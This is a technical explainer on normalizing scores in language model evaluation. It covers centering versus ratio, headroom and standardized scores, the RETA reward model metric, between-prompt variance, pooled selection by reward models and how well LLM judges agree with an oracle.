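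Win rates crowded near 0 or 100 percent are the easiest sign that a baseline is too strong or too weak. For more detail, the evaluator can count how many policies beat the baseline on each prompt and plot the counts. With o3 as the baseline, the counts for most prompts were at or near zero. With Llama 4 Maverick they clustered near the maximum, and with Gemma 3 27B they were spread fairly evenly.

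An average win rate near 50 percent doesn't guarantee a good baseline. The new baseline in the invented example beat both A and B on every easy prompt and lost to both on every hard one, so A and B each had a win rate of exactly 50 percent. The win counts for each prompt would show that the policies won either every comparison or none. The evaluator should also read some of the prompts on which every policy won, since the baseline may have refused to answer or returned a broken response.

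Other problems show up only against a different opponent, so the evaluator can run a second baseline on a sample of the prompts or compare a few neighbouring policies directly. If B scores higher than C against the baseline but loses to C head to head by more than chance would explain, the baseline is probably a poor guide to that pair, and the direct result is better evidence of which one the judge prefers.

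## Scoring responses relative to the prompt average

An evaluator with numerical scores can compare each response with the prompt average instead of a baseline model's response, since the average depends less on any single response. Evaluators usually estimate that average by sampling reference responses separately, so that no response counts toward its own average. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that including a response in the average of a group of $G$ responses multiplies its distance from the average by $(G-1)/G$, so with four responses each distance is a quarter too small. This doesn't change rankings if every prompt has the same number of responses.

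### Four ways to normalize a score

Let $s$ be a response's score, $b_x$ the prompt average, $\sigma_x$ the standard deviation of the reference responses' scores, and $U$ the highest possible score. The last column of the table gives the result for a response that scores 5 on a prompt with an average of 4, a standard deviation of 2 and a maximum of 10.

| Normalization | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
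| Difference (centering) | $s-b_x$ | 1 |
| Ratio | $s/b_x$ | 1.25 |
| Share of the remaining headroom | $(s-b_x)/(U-b_x)$ | 0.167 |
| Standardization within the prompt | $(s-b_x)/\sigma_x$ | 0.5 |

The hypothetical policies B and C show that the choice can change which policy ranks higher. Suppose half the prompts are easy and the reference responses come from the original baseline, so the prompt averages are 8 on easy prompts and 4 on hard ones.

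| Normalization | B, easy | B, hard | B, mean | C, easy | C, hard | C, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Ratio | 1.063 | 1.25 | 1.156 | 1.188 | 1 | 1.094 |
| Headroom | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.208 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 |

The two policies tie on differences, B wins on ratios, and C wins on headroom. Standardization could favour either, depending on how much the reference responses vary. With a standard deviation of 0.5 on easy prompts and 2 on hard ones, C wins 1.5 to 0.75. With the two standard deviations swapped, B wins 1.125 to 0.375.

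### What a gain on a hard prompt is worth

These results differ because each formula weights the same improvement differently. With differences, a one-point gain counts the same on every prompt. Ratios measure a gain relative to the prompt average, so going from 4 to 5 counts the same as going from 8 to 10. Headroom scoring measures how much of the gap between the prompt average and a perfect score the response closes, so going from 8 to 9 counts the same as going from 4 to 7. Standardization gives more weight to a gain that is unusual among the reference responses.

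Every formula multiplies the gain $s-b_x$ by a weight, and the ratio also adds a constant of 1. The weights are $1$, $1/b_x$, $1/(U-b_x)$ and $1/\sigma_x$. In the example, a point gained on the hard prompt counts twice as much as one gained on the easy prompt under the ratio, and a third as much under headroom.

Weighting prompts this way affects the ranking just as changing the mix of prompts would. With equal numbers of easy and hard prompts, averaging ratios ranks B and C as their raw averages would if only a third of the prompts were easy, and averaging headroom shares ranks them as if three quarters were easy. An evaluator who samples prompts to match a target mix and then divides scores by prompt averages is no longer ranking policies for that mix.

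Education researchers have met the same problem with Hake's normalized gain, a common measure of a class's progress that divides the rise in the average test score by the largest rise possible. *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) concludes that this measure overcorrects for the limited room at the top of the scale and favours classes that start with higher scores. In the invented example, it favours C, whose gains are all on easy prompts. The paper prefers a form of standardization, but that too can make the same raw gain count for more near the top of the scale, because the standard deviation falls when scores bunch together just below the maximum.

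The weights are easiest to compare when every response is either right or wrong. The prompt average is then the pass rate $p$, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

| Pass rate | Difference | Ratio | Headroom | Standardization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 20 | 1.05 | 4.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 95% | 1 | 1.05 | 20 | 4.6 |

Standardization gives extra weight to very hard and very easy prompts. It is also undefined when all the reference responses get the same mark, because the standard deviation is then zero. Bay and Yearick estimate that this would happen for 44 percent of groups of eight responses on a set of 215,608 mathematics problems.

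Most experiments with these weights come from reinforcement learning, where a policy answers each prompt several times and training favours the responses that score above the group's average. GRPO, the common method, divides each score's difference from the average by the group's standard deviation. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides it by the pass rate instead, which concentrates learning on hard problems. Two policies trained this way, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, matched or beat those trained with GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks.

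Smaller experiments found less effect from the choice of normalization. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), it made little difference to a billion-parameter model after 80 training steps. *ANCORA* (2026) reports no large or consistent difference in early runs, which were not a controlled comparison. Short runs may miss the benefit. In one test on school mathematics in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, the paper's method started more slowly than the others and overtook them only after about 30 passes through the data.

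Even a clear advantage in training would not settle how to score an evaluation. It would show that a policy learns more from hard problems, but not how much users value better answers to them.

### Subtraction leaves the order alone

When all policies answer the same prompts, subtracting the prompt averages cannot change the order of their mean scores. For policy $m$ and $N$ prompts,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_x (s_{mx}-b_x) = \bar s_m - \bar b.$$

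The last term, $\bar b$, is the same for every policy, so the gap between any two is

$$(\bar s_B-\bar b)-(\bar s_C-\bar b)=\bar s_B-\bar s_C.$$

The proof works for any values of $b_x$, including badly estimated ones. Centering also leaves the gap between two policies unchanged on each prompt, so a statistical test on those gaps gives the same result. On a shared prompt set, centering therefore makes the policies' averages easier to read, since zero now means typical, but does not improve the ranking.

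The same argument applies to statistical models that give each prompt its own term. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) notes that its shared item term doesn't affect the ranking when every language model answers the same items. This is true for scores on the log-odds scale, where the term is added, but not necessarily for averages of predicted probabilities.

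Division is different. After dividing by the prompt average, the gap between B and C becomes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \frac{s_{Bx}-s_{Cx}}{b_x}.$$

A prompt with an average of 2 now counts four times as much as one with an average of 8. A prompt also gets extra weight if its reference responses happened to be poor, so errors in the averages affect the result. As long as the averages are positive, this weighting can change the order of two policies only if each is better on some of the prompts. B is better than A on every prompt, so all the terms in their difference have the same sign and B still ranks higher.

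Dividing one overall average by another avoids this problem. B and C both gain 0.75 points on average, and the average headroom is 4, so both capture 18.75 percent of it and they tie again. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, use a measure of this type to find out how much a flawed reward model costs:

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}.$$

Here $J$ is a policy's average true reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy after optimization with the reward model under test, and $\pi^*$ is the policy after the same optimization with the true reward. A result of 0.6 means optimizing with the reward model produced 60 percent of the achievable gain. All reward models tested against the same true reward share a denominator, so dividing doesn't affect their ranking. Landesberg's figure of 21 percent, for a judge choosing among four responses,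 is also a share of the achievable gain.

Normalizing several benchmarks separately and then averaging them also weights some more heavily than others. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rescales each benchmark so that a weaker reference model scores 0 and a stronger one scores 1. This preserves the order of models on each benchmark, but benchmarks on which the two references score close together have more influence on the combined score. The report warns that combined scores are directly comparable only when they use the same references.

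### When subtraction does change the result

Subtracting the prompt average can correct a ranking when policies answer different prompts. In the earlier example, A averaged 7.2 on a set that was 80 percent easy, and B averaged 5.7 on a set that was 20 percent easy. The prompt averages have a mean of 7.2 over A's set and 4.8 over B's, so the centered scores are 0 for A and 0.9 for B. The difference of 0.9 equals B's lead over A when both answer B's prompts.

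In *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, Kang (2026) simulated evaluations in which the true ranking was known. When every system took every test, raw averages ranked them all correctly. In a simulation of eight security products, where the tests differed greatly in difficulty and only 67 percent of the product and test combinations had results, the rank correlation between the raw averages and the true ranking fell to 0.809. The second-best product, which had mostly faced sophisticated attacks, dropped to fifth, and the third-best rose to first. The correlation was the same to three decimals over 20 runs, so the error came from which products took which tests and would not shrink with more trials of each. Kang designed the gaps in the data to be unfair, with some weak products facing only easy attacks. Gaps unrelated to difficulty would distort the ranking less.

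Centering removes the prompt effect but leaves the interaction. C's centered score is 1.5 on easy prompts and 0 on hard ones, so it averages 1.2 on A's mostly easy set and 0.3 on B's mostly hard set. B averages 0.6 and 0.9 on the same two sets. If C answered A's set and B answered its own, C would lead 1.2 to 0.9, although B scores higher than C on the mostly hard set. To compare them fairly, the evaluator would still have to reweight both sets to the same mix of easy and hard prompts.

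The correction also requires the same reference policy for every policy being compared. If each policy is scored relative to its own previous version, one that improved from 4 to 5 looks better than one that improved from 8 to 8.5. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (Nematallah, 2026) describes this mistake in tests of computer hardware. Researchers sometimes divide a design's speed on several processor cores by its own speed on one core, so a design that is faster in both cases can get a lower score than a slower design.

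Subtraction also matters when a decision pools responses to different prompts. Suppose the developer from the earlier example again keeps the two best of eight responses, but centers the true quality scores first. C's easy-prompt response now has the highest score, at 1.5, and B's hard-prompt response is second, at 1. The developer therefore keeps B's hard-prompt response, which has a quality of 5, instead of B's easy-prompt response, which has a quality of 8.5. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski centered the scores of real reward models, the responses selected from a pool usually got worse.

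### Ratios depend on the reference and on the zero

A ranking by average ratio can change when the evaluator changes the reference policy. Suppose 60 percent of the prompts are easy. If the reference policy averages 8 on easy prompts and 4 on hard ones, B leads C by 1.138 to 1.113. With a reference policy that averages 7 on easy prompts and 6 on hard ones, C leads B by 1.081 to 1.062, even though B's and C's responses haven't changed.

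Computer scientists have long known about this problem from comparing machines. *Effective Communication of Scientific Results* (2024) cites an article by Philip Fleming and John Wallace on why arithmetic averages of normalized results are wrong, and warns that these averages can support the opposite conclusion to the one the data support. When the reference values are similar, the arithmetic average may be close enough because the weights are nearly equal.

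Nematallah recommends the geometric mean for relative changes. It multiplies the $N$ ratios together and takes the $N$th root:

$$\Big(\prod_x \frac{s_{mx}}{b_x}\Big)^{1/N} = \frac{\big(\prod_x s_{mx}\big)^{1/N}}{\big(\prod_x b_x\big)^{1/N}}.$$

The denominator is the same for every policy, so it can't affect their order. The proof is the same as for subtraction, but applied to logarithms. With 60 percent easy prompts, B's geometric mean is 2.3 percent higher than C's whichever reference the evaluator uses.

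The geometric mean still assumes that relative gains are what matter. If absolute gains matter and all scores are on the same scale, Nematallah's rule gives the ordinary average of the raw scores, under which B and C tie on an even mix. The geometric mean is also zero if any score is zero, however high the others are.

Both averages of ratios make sense only if zero means no quality. If the evaluator relabels the 0-to-10 scale as 10 to 20, every gap between responses stays the same. But with 60 percent easy prompts and the original reference, B's average ratio becomes 1.045 and C's becomes 1.050, so C now leads. Differences, headroom shares and standardized scores do not change, because the added 10 cancels.

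The 1-to-10 scales common in this field have no true zero. *How to train your model organism* (2026), which evaluates models that researchers modify to study particular behaviours, divides each modified model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions by the original model's. This works because an accuracy of zero has a clear meaning. The paper does the same with scores on MT-bench, where the lowest possible rating is 1. If the original model scores 8, a model that gets the lowest rating on every question still keeps 12.5 percent of the original's score. The paper also caps its ratios at 1, which is reasonable for checking that a model hasn't lost ability but would give B and C identical scores.

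An evaluator can first subtract the lowest possible score from each score. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) does this and rescales the results to run from 0 to 100, to compare judges that use different numerical scales. The lowest possible rating then becomes zero, but a judge may still give it to a response that has some value.

The lowest possible score can also differ between prompts. *PRBench* (2025) has a language model check responses against lists of weighted criteria, some with negative weights for faults. A score of zero is the worst result on a prompt with only positive criteria, but it is the midpoint on a prompt with one criterion worth +10 and another worth −10, where scores run from −1 to 1. The benchmark therefore also reports scores adjusted for each prompt's minimum.

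Raw reward model scores are especially unsuited to division by the prompt average, because their zero point is arbitrary for each prompt. Suppose two responses to a prompt score 3 and 1. Their average is 2, and the ratios are 1.5 and 0.5. Subtracting 3 from both scores doesn't change which response is preferred, but the average becomes −1 and the ratios become 0 and 2, so the worse response gets the higher ratio.

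### How RETA scores a reward model

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models*, apply ratio normalization to tests of reward models. Their measure is RETA, short for "reliability at η", where η is the fraction of responses that the reward model selects. Computing RETA takes four steps.

1. A reference policy writes many responses to each prompt, and an oracle rates them all.
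2. The reward model under test scores the same responses, and the evaluator keeps the top fraction η for each prompt.
3. The evaluator averages the oracle scores of the responses kept.
4. The evaluator divides that figure by the average oracle score of all the responses to the prompt, then averages the results over prompts.

In symbols, with $J$ for the oracle score and $T_x$ for the reward model's top fraction on prompt $x$,

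$$\text{RETA}(\eta) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x \in Q} \frac{\text{mean of } J \text{ over } T_x}{\text{mean of } J \text{ over all responses to } x},$$

where $Q$ is the set of prompts. A reward model that chose at random would score 1. The reward model's own numbers serve only to rank responses to the same prompt, so its arbitrary offset cannot affect the result. For the same reason, RETA can't show whether the reward model's scores are comparable between prompts.

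Chen and colleagues selected 100 varied prompts from the test portion of Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and generated 256 responses to each with Llama-2-7B-Chat. GPT-4 rated each response ten times on a scale from 1 to 10, with a reference answer for comparison, and the researchers averaged the ratings. The ratings cost about $200 and can be reused to test other reward models on the same responses.

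To make the estimate steadier, they repeatedly draw samples of roughly 120 to 200 of the 256 responses, find the top quarter of each sample, and average the results.

The researchers keep a fraction of the responses because tests based on a single choice were unstable. On one ranking measure, the reward model RM5H-7B came ninth out of ten when they looked at its best response and second when they looked at its second-best. The table shows some of the results for the top quarter. The last column is the share of the chosen responses that GPT-4 preferred to its own answer.

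| Reward model | Accuracy on the original test pairs | RETA | Wins against GPT-4's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 100% | 1.1840 | 52.9% |
| Starling-7B | 70.64% | 1.0626 | 32.9% |
| Deberta-0.3B | 71.68% | 1.0608 | 30.6% |
| Ziya-7B | 65.72% | 1.0390 | 27.6% |
| RAFT-3B | 83.34% | 1.0363 | 27.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 63.21% | 1.0322 | 27.1% |

Even perfect selection by the oracle's ratings raises quality by only 18.4 percent, since all the responses come from one policy. Starling-7B achieves about a third of that gain. The oracle's figure is probably a little too high, because the same ratings are used to select the responses and to measure their quality, so some of the chosen responses were rated too high by chance.

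RAFT-3B has the highest test accuracy of the ten reward models but the second-lowest RETA. Chen and colleagues suspect that test data leaked into its training. That is possible, but the accuracy test uses people's choices between responses in the original dataset, while RETA uses GPT-4's ratings of responses from Llama 2. A reward model could learn the first task well and do badly on the second without any leak.

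The best reward model also depends on η. Deberta-0.3B did better than Starling-7B when η was above about a third, but its results got worse when it picked only a few top responses. A developer who plans to keep half of the responses as training data should not choose a reward model by its result for the top 1 percent.

### Testing the claim about prompt selection

Chen and colleagues divide by the prompt average partly to make results depend less on which prompts the evaluator happens to choose. Their evidence uses a quantity they call prompt perplexity, although it measures the responses:

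$$\text{prompt perplexity}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathrm{PPL}(y_j \mid x).$$

This is the average perplexity of the $N$ responses to prompt $x$, computed by the policy that generated them. Like any response perplexity, it isn't a direct measure of difficulty.

They then plotted each reward model's result against prompt perplexity. Without the division, the curves fell as perplexity rose. The curves looked flatter after the division, and the researchers concluded that it reduces the influence of prompt selection.

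The plots show only smooth fitted curves, without results for individual prompts or any measure of how well the curves fit. The vertical axis runs from 10 percent below the average to 10 percent above it. The ten reward models' RETA scores lie between 1.032 and 1.063, a range about a seventh the length of the axis. A curve that looks nearly flat could therefore vary by more than the difference between the best and worst reward models' scores.

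Dividing by the prompt average was also almost certain to flatten the curves somewhat. The responses a reward model picks are only 3 to 6 percent better than average, so the undivided score is mostly the prompt average. The undivided curves therefore fall mainly because GPT-4 gave lower ratings to responses on high-perplexity prompts. Dividing by the prompt average removes most of that trend, but subtracting it would too. Chen and colleagues don't report results for subtraction, so their test gives no reason to prefer a ratio.

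A flatter curve also doesn't show that the ranking of reward models is more stable. All ten chose from the same responses to the same prompts, so subtraction would not change their order, and division can change it only by giving more weight to prompts with low averages. That effect seems to have been small. When the researchers averaged the top 32 of 128 responses without dividing, the ranking was very similar, with RM5H-7B as the main exception. The win rates in the table don't involve division either, and they mostly agree with RETA. This supports choosing a top fraction of the responses more than it supports the ratio. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since GPT-4 was the judge both times.

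The missing zero affects RETA as well. If a prompt's average is 2 and the chosen responses average 3, the ratio is 1.5. On a scale from 0 to 9, the same ratings would be 1 and 2, and the ratio would be 2. For a prompt with an average of 8 and chosen responses at 9, the same relabeling raises the ratio only from 1.125 to 1.143. The start of the scale therefore affects how much the prompts with the lowest averages count. The maximum rating of 10 matters too, because a prompt with an average of 9 can contribute at most 1.11.

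All the helpfulness results also come from one reference policy, released in 2023. Newer policies may do badly on different prompts and make mistakes that are harder to detect. Some evidence from Wen and colleagues suggests that the choice of policy may not matter much. They built test sets from the responses of four models and checked how well a reward model's accuracy on each set predicted its performance at picking the best of several responses. The correlations ranged only from 0.64 to 0.70, and using responses from the policy that the reward model would later help to optimize gave no consistent advantage. But they tested accuracy on pairs of responses, and their four models were of similar size.

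No one seems to have independently replicated RETA or used it since. An evaluator could run a more direct test without new ratings by splitting the 100 prompts into halves with high and low averages and ranking the ten reward models on each half. The test would compare how well the two rankings agree when the models are scored by ratios, by differences and by plain oracle scores. Differences and plain scores would have to give the same ranking within each half, so any advantage for ratios would come from how they weight the prompts.

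## Deciding whether to keep score differences between prompts

If a reward model gives the responses to one prompt an average score of 8 and the responses to another an average of 4, the first set may really be better, perhaps because its prompt is easier, or the gap may be an arbitrary offset. Subtracting each prompt's average removes the gap in either case. In the earlier example of keeping the two best of eight responses, one reward model added 4 to every hard-prompt score. Centering its scores would have removed the easy prompt's real advantage along with the error, so the same two responses would still have been wrongly selected.

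### Comparing the scores with human ratings

An evaluator can get some idea of which explanation is right by having people rate responses to many prompts and checking whether the ratings differ between prompts as much as the scores do. The usual measure is the between-prompt share of variance,

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between prompts and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance among responses to the same prompt. It equals the correlation one would expect between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. If the share is 0, one response's score says nothing about the next response's. If it is 1, all responses to a prompt get the same score. An estimate can fall slightly below zero by chance.

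Modrzejewski and Radzikowski computed this share for HelpSteer2 and for its predecessor, HelpSteer, in which one person rated each response from 0 to 4. They used six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and two Claude models as judges.

| Source of the scores | Share on HelpSteer2 | Share on HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| Six reward models | 0.34–0.64 | 0.45–0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
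| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

On HelpSteer2, the reward models' scores differed greatly between prompts, while people's ratings did not. The differences in the models' scores may be artefacts, but the way people gave the ratings could also explain the result. People rated the two responses to each prompt one after the other, and may have judged each against the other. In the training data, the two helpfulness ratings had a slight negative correlation (−0.08), as they would if a good response made the other look worse. But complexity ratings had a between-prompt share of 0.64, so the raters did register some differences between prompts. The two datasets also differ in their responses and raters, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski could not separate these causes.

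The gap on HelpSteer is smaller than it looks. A single rater's opinion is noisy, and the noise counts as variation within prompts, which lowers the human share. Correcting for this raises the share to between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on how reliable we assume a rater is.

Even if the shares are similar, the reward model could give its high scores to different prompts than the raters do, so the evaluator should also correlate each prompt's average score with its average rating. On HelpSteer, these correlations were 0.40 to 0.58 for the six reward models. Some of that comes from using the same four responses for both averages, since one excellent response raises both. When the scores came from half of the responses and the ratings from the other half, the correlations fell to 0.22 to 0.31. The human ratings of the two halves correlated at 0.38, so the reward model scores reflected a fair amount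 of what people agreed on. On HelpSteer2, the same check gave correlations within 0.08 of zero.

In another test, the researchers replaced every prompt with a fixed instruction such as "Please respond." The reward models' scores still varied considerably between the original prompts, presumably because responses to the same prompt share a subject and style. But on HelpSteer, the scores' correlations with the average human ratings dropped to between −0.03 and 0.15. Evidently, some of the difference between prompts comes from the responses alone, and the part that matches human ratings depends on the model reading the prompt.

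### What centering does to a pooled selection

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski designed their protocol, Poolwise, to test the consequences directly. It uses pooled selection, which puts the responses to all the prompts in one pool and keeps the 30 percent that a reward model scores highest. It then measures the average human rating of the responses kept. HelpSteer's validation set supplied 378 prompts with four responses each, so Poolwise kept 454 of the 1,512 responses for each reward model.

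The researchers made the selection once with raw scores and once with centered scores. They estimated each prompt's average score from twelve reference responses by two small language models. Centering can't change the order of responses to the same prompt, but it lowered the quality of the selected set for all six reward models. Promoted responses are those that only the centered scores selected, and displaced responses are those that only the raw scores selected.

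| Reward model | Share of the set exchanged | Rating of promoted responses | Rating of displaced responses | Change in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 | −0.333 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 | −0.264 |
| URM-8B | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 | −0.150 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 | −0.148 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 | −0.128 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 | −0.066 |

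The last column follows from the other three. If $f$ is the fraction of the set exchanged, then

$$\text{change} = f\,(\bar u_{\text{promoted}}-\bar u_{\text{displaced}}),$$

where $\bar u$ is an average rating. For the first model, this is 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31), or −0.33. Responses that both selections keep don't affect the difference.

Random selection would have given an average rating of 2.83, and the first Skywork model's raw scores gave 3.27. Centering therefore eliminated about three quarters of that model's advantage over random selection, and about 14 percent of DPA's. The losses came from selecting more responses to prompts whose responses people rated lower. Depending on the reward model, centering removed 29 to 102 responses from the highest-rated third of prompts and added 28 to 91 from the lowest-rated third.

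Nearly all the room for improvement was also in how the places were distributed among prompts. Suppose an evaluator keeps a reward model's ranking within each prompt but uses the human ratings to decide how many responses to take from each. With raw scores, that would raise the average by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the rankings within prompts as well would add only 0.035 to 0.055. These figures overstate what a real reward model could gain, because they are calculated as if a single person's rating, quirks included, were the response's true quality.

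The loss from centering appeared at every cutoff from 10 to 70 percent. At 30 percent, the loss was 0.10 points with one Claude judge and 0.21 with the other. Centering also clearly lowered the scores of selected news summaries for four of the six reward models, with no clear change for the other two. These summaries were scored by how many of the facts in a human summary they contained. On IFEval, whose prompts contain instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, centering reduced the share of selected responses that followed all their instructions by 6 to 11 percentage points. Knowing which prompts were easy was especially useful on IFEval because the six candidate responses either all passed or all failed on half of the prompts.

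Subtracting only part of the prompt average did no better. When the researchers used half of the prompts to choose what fraction to subtract from the other half's scores, the best fraction was zero in all but one case, where it was a tenth. They also fitted formulas that weighted a response's centered score and its prompt average separately, but these did not clearly improve on raw scores. The size of the loss depended on the reference responses. It was larger for every reward model when the references came from Qwen3-1.7B alone, and smaller with references from Phi-3.5-mini than with those from either of the other two generators.

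On HelpSteer, differences between prompts made up a larger share of the variance in every reward model's scores than in people's ratings, but removing them from the scores still made the selection worse. A larger share is therefore not enough reason to remove them. The three selection tests did not include HelpSteer2, so they don't show what would happen when ratings don't differ between prompts.

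### Training with correct, permuted and omitted prompt means

If the average for a prompt contains useful information, teaching it to a reward model should improve pooled selection. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this by changing one part of the training loss. For a group of responses to one prompt, the average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (r_j-h_j)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j-\bar e)^2 + (\bar r-\bar h)^2.$$

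Here $r_j$ is a response's score, $h_j$ is its human rating, and $e_j=r_j-h_j$. The first part penalizes errors in the differences between responses. The second penalizes a gap between the average score and the average rating.

The researchers trained three versions of each reward model on the same differences between responses, using 5,239 HelpSteer prompts. The first version also had each prompt's correct average rating as a target, the second had the same averages shuffled so that each prompt's target came from another prompt, and the third had no target for the average. The researchers trained each version five times with different random seeds and tested it on 1,123 new prompts.

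| Model size | Prompt means in training | Average rating of the selected 30% | Accuracy within prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Correct | 3.345 | 75.3% |
| 1.7 billion | Permuted | 3.234 | 74.7% |
| 1.7 billion | Omitted | 3.226 | 76.1% |
| 0.6 billion | Correct | 3.297 | 73.4% |
| 0.6 billion | Permuted | 3.175 | 73.7% |
| 0.6 billion | Omitted | 3.202 | 74.2% |

The models with the correct means had the best selection at both sizes and with every seed. The models without means were the most accurate at choosing between responses to the same prompt, but they beat the correct-mean models by less than a point. A developer who used that accuracy to choose among versions of the larger model, as ordinary reward model benchmarks encourage, would have picked the one with the worst selection.

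The researchers got a similar result when they trained on 6,667 pairs from HelpSteer2 and tested on HelpSteer. At the larger size, using the correct means gave a selected set rated 0.08 points higher than using permuted means, 0.06 higher than using no means and 0.18 higher than Bradley–Terry training. This is a little surprising, since HelpSteer2's ratings hardly differ between prompts. The correct-mean model was also the most accurate at ranking responses within prompts, which may explain some of the gain. But when choosing the best of four responses to a prompt, it beat the permuted version by only 0.02 points, with an interval that included zero.

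The researchers chose the training settings for the correct-mean version and reused them for the control versions, which may have put the controls at a disadvantage. All these models were also small.

Nobody has shown that the better selection produces a better policy, and this is a larger gap in the evidence. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski made a preliminary attempt, using direct preference optimization on data filtered by raw or by centered scores. The two filtered sets shared less than half of their responses. Neither resulting policy beat the other, but each won only 50 to 51 percent of comparisons with the starting model. When the order of the responses was swapped, one judge kept its verdict on only about a quarter of the prompts, and the other on about a tenth. The test could therefore easily have missed a real benefit.

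The training set with the highest average rating may not be the best one. Selecting by raw scores takes more responses from prompts that already get good answers, so the policy gets less training on what it does badly. The earlier results from Xiao and colleagues suggest that this isn't always harmful, at least for weaker policies.

### Agreement between prompts can hide bad choices within them

The differences between prompts that help with filtering can mislead an evaluator who is testing a judge for another purpose. The judge that Landesberg tested had a correlation of 0.47 with the oracle but captured only 21 percent of the possible improvement when choosing among four responses. Splitting each score into a prompt average and a deviation from it shows how both could be true. Differences between prompts made up 74 percent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 percent of the variance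 in the oracle's. The overall correlation is then approximately

$$r = \sqrt{0.74\times0.81}\;r_b+\sqrt{0.26\times0.19}\;r_w \approx 0.77\,r_b+0.22\,r_w,$$

where $r_b$ is the correlation between the prompt averages and $r_w$ is the correlation between the deviations. Landesberg measured $r_w$ at 0.27, which contributes 0.06 to the total. The other 0.41 comes from agreement about prompts and implies an $r_b$ of about 0.53. If the judge had known nothing about which response to a given prompt was better, its overall correlation would still have been 0.41.

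The judge picked the best of the four responses 31.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. It might still be a useful filter because it agreed moderately well with the oracle about which prompts had good responses.

Landesberg repeated the test with five other judges on a sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Improvement captured |
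|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

All five judges agreed with the oracle less within prompts than overall. The overall correlation still ranked them correctly, so it has some value for choosing a judge, but a developer can't use it to predict how much the judge will help.

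Two common practices make the overall correlation even less informative. One is recalibration, which stretches or compresses a judge's scale to match the oracle's. Recalibration that preserved the order of the scores raised the overall correlation by about 23 percent on average but left the captured improvement almost unchanged. The other is including obviously bad responses in the test. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response for each prompt, the original judge's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its captured improvement from 21 to 67 percent, but the judge was no better at choosing among the four serious candidates.

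Candidate responses from a single policy may be even harder to tell apart. In a pilot where one policy wrote all the responses, the overall correlation was 0.70 and the judge captured 2.2 percent of the possible improvement. The pilot had only 24 prompts, so the 2.2 percent figure is very uncertain.

### Reward models with a common scale

A developer who needs comparable scores across prompts could train a reward model on a signal with a fixed meaning. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) takes its signal from users' reactions in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with language models. A language model sorted each user's next message into one of five levels of satisfaction. Most messages contained no clear judgment of the previous response, and only about 1 percent in an initial sample were openly positive. After recovering some indirect signs of approval and dropping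 the neutral cases, the researchers had 186,000 responses labeled from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction).

The reward model estimates the probability that the label $y$ is above each of the first three levels, and its score is

$$R = 1 + P(y>1)+P(y>2)+P(y>3).$$

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 2.7. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt would change these probabilities and the loss, so training determines the offset, as it does with ordinary ratings.

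Peng and colleagues tested whether scores are comparable across prompts, using 948 held-out responses that had drawn positive or negative reactions. They measured how often a response that satisfied its user scored above one that did not. The two responses usually answered different prompts. WildReward did better than the conventional reward models trained on preference pairs, but unlike those models, it was trained on labels from the same website and nearly the same labeling procedure as the test. A model could also do well by learning which requests tend to leave users dissatisfied, whatever the response.

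The advantage did not carry over to pooled selection on HelpSteer. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that WildReward's selected set had an average rating of 3.24, within the 3.20 to 3.33 range of the six other reward models. Centering lowered this average by 0.165 points, also a typical loss. Satisfaction in a chat may differ from helpfulness on HelpSteer's scale, and a reward model with a common scale for one doesn't necessarily have a good scale for the other.

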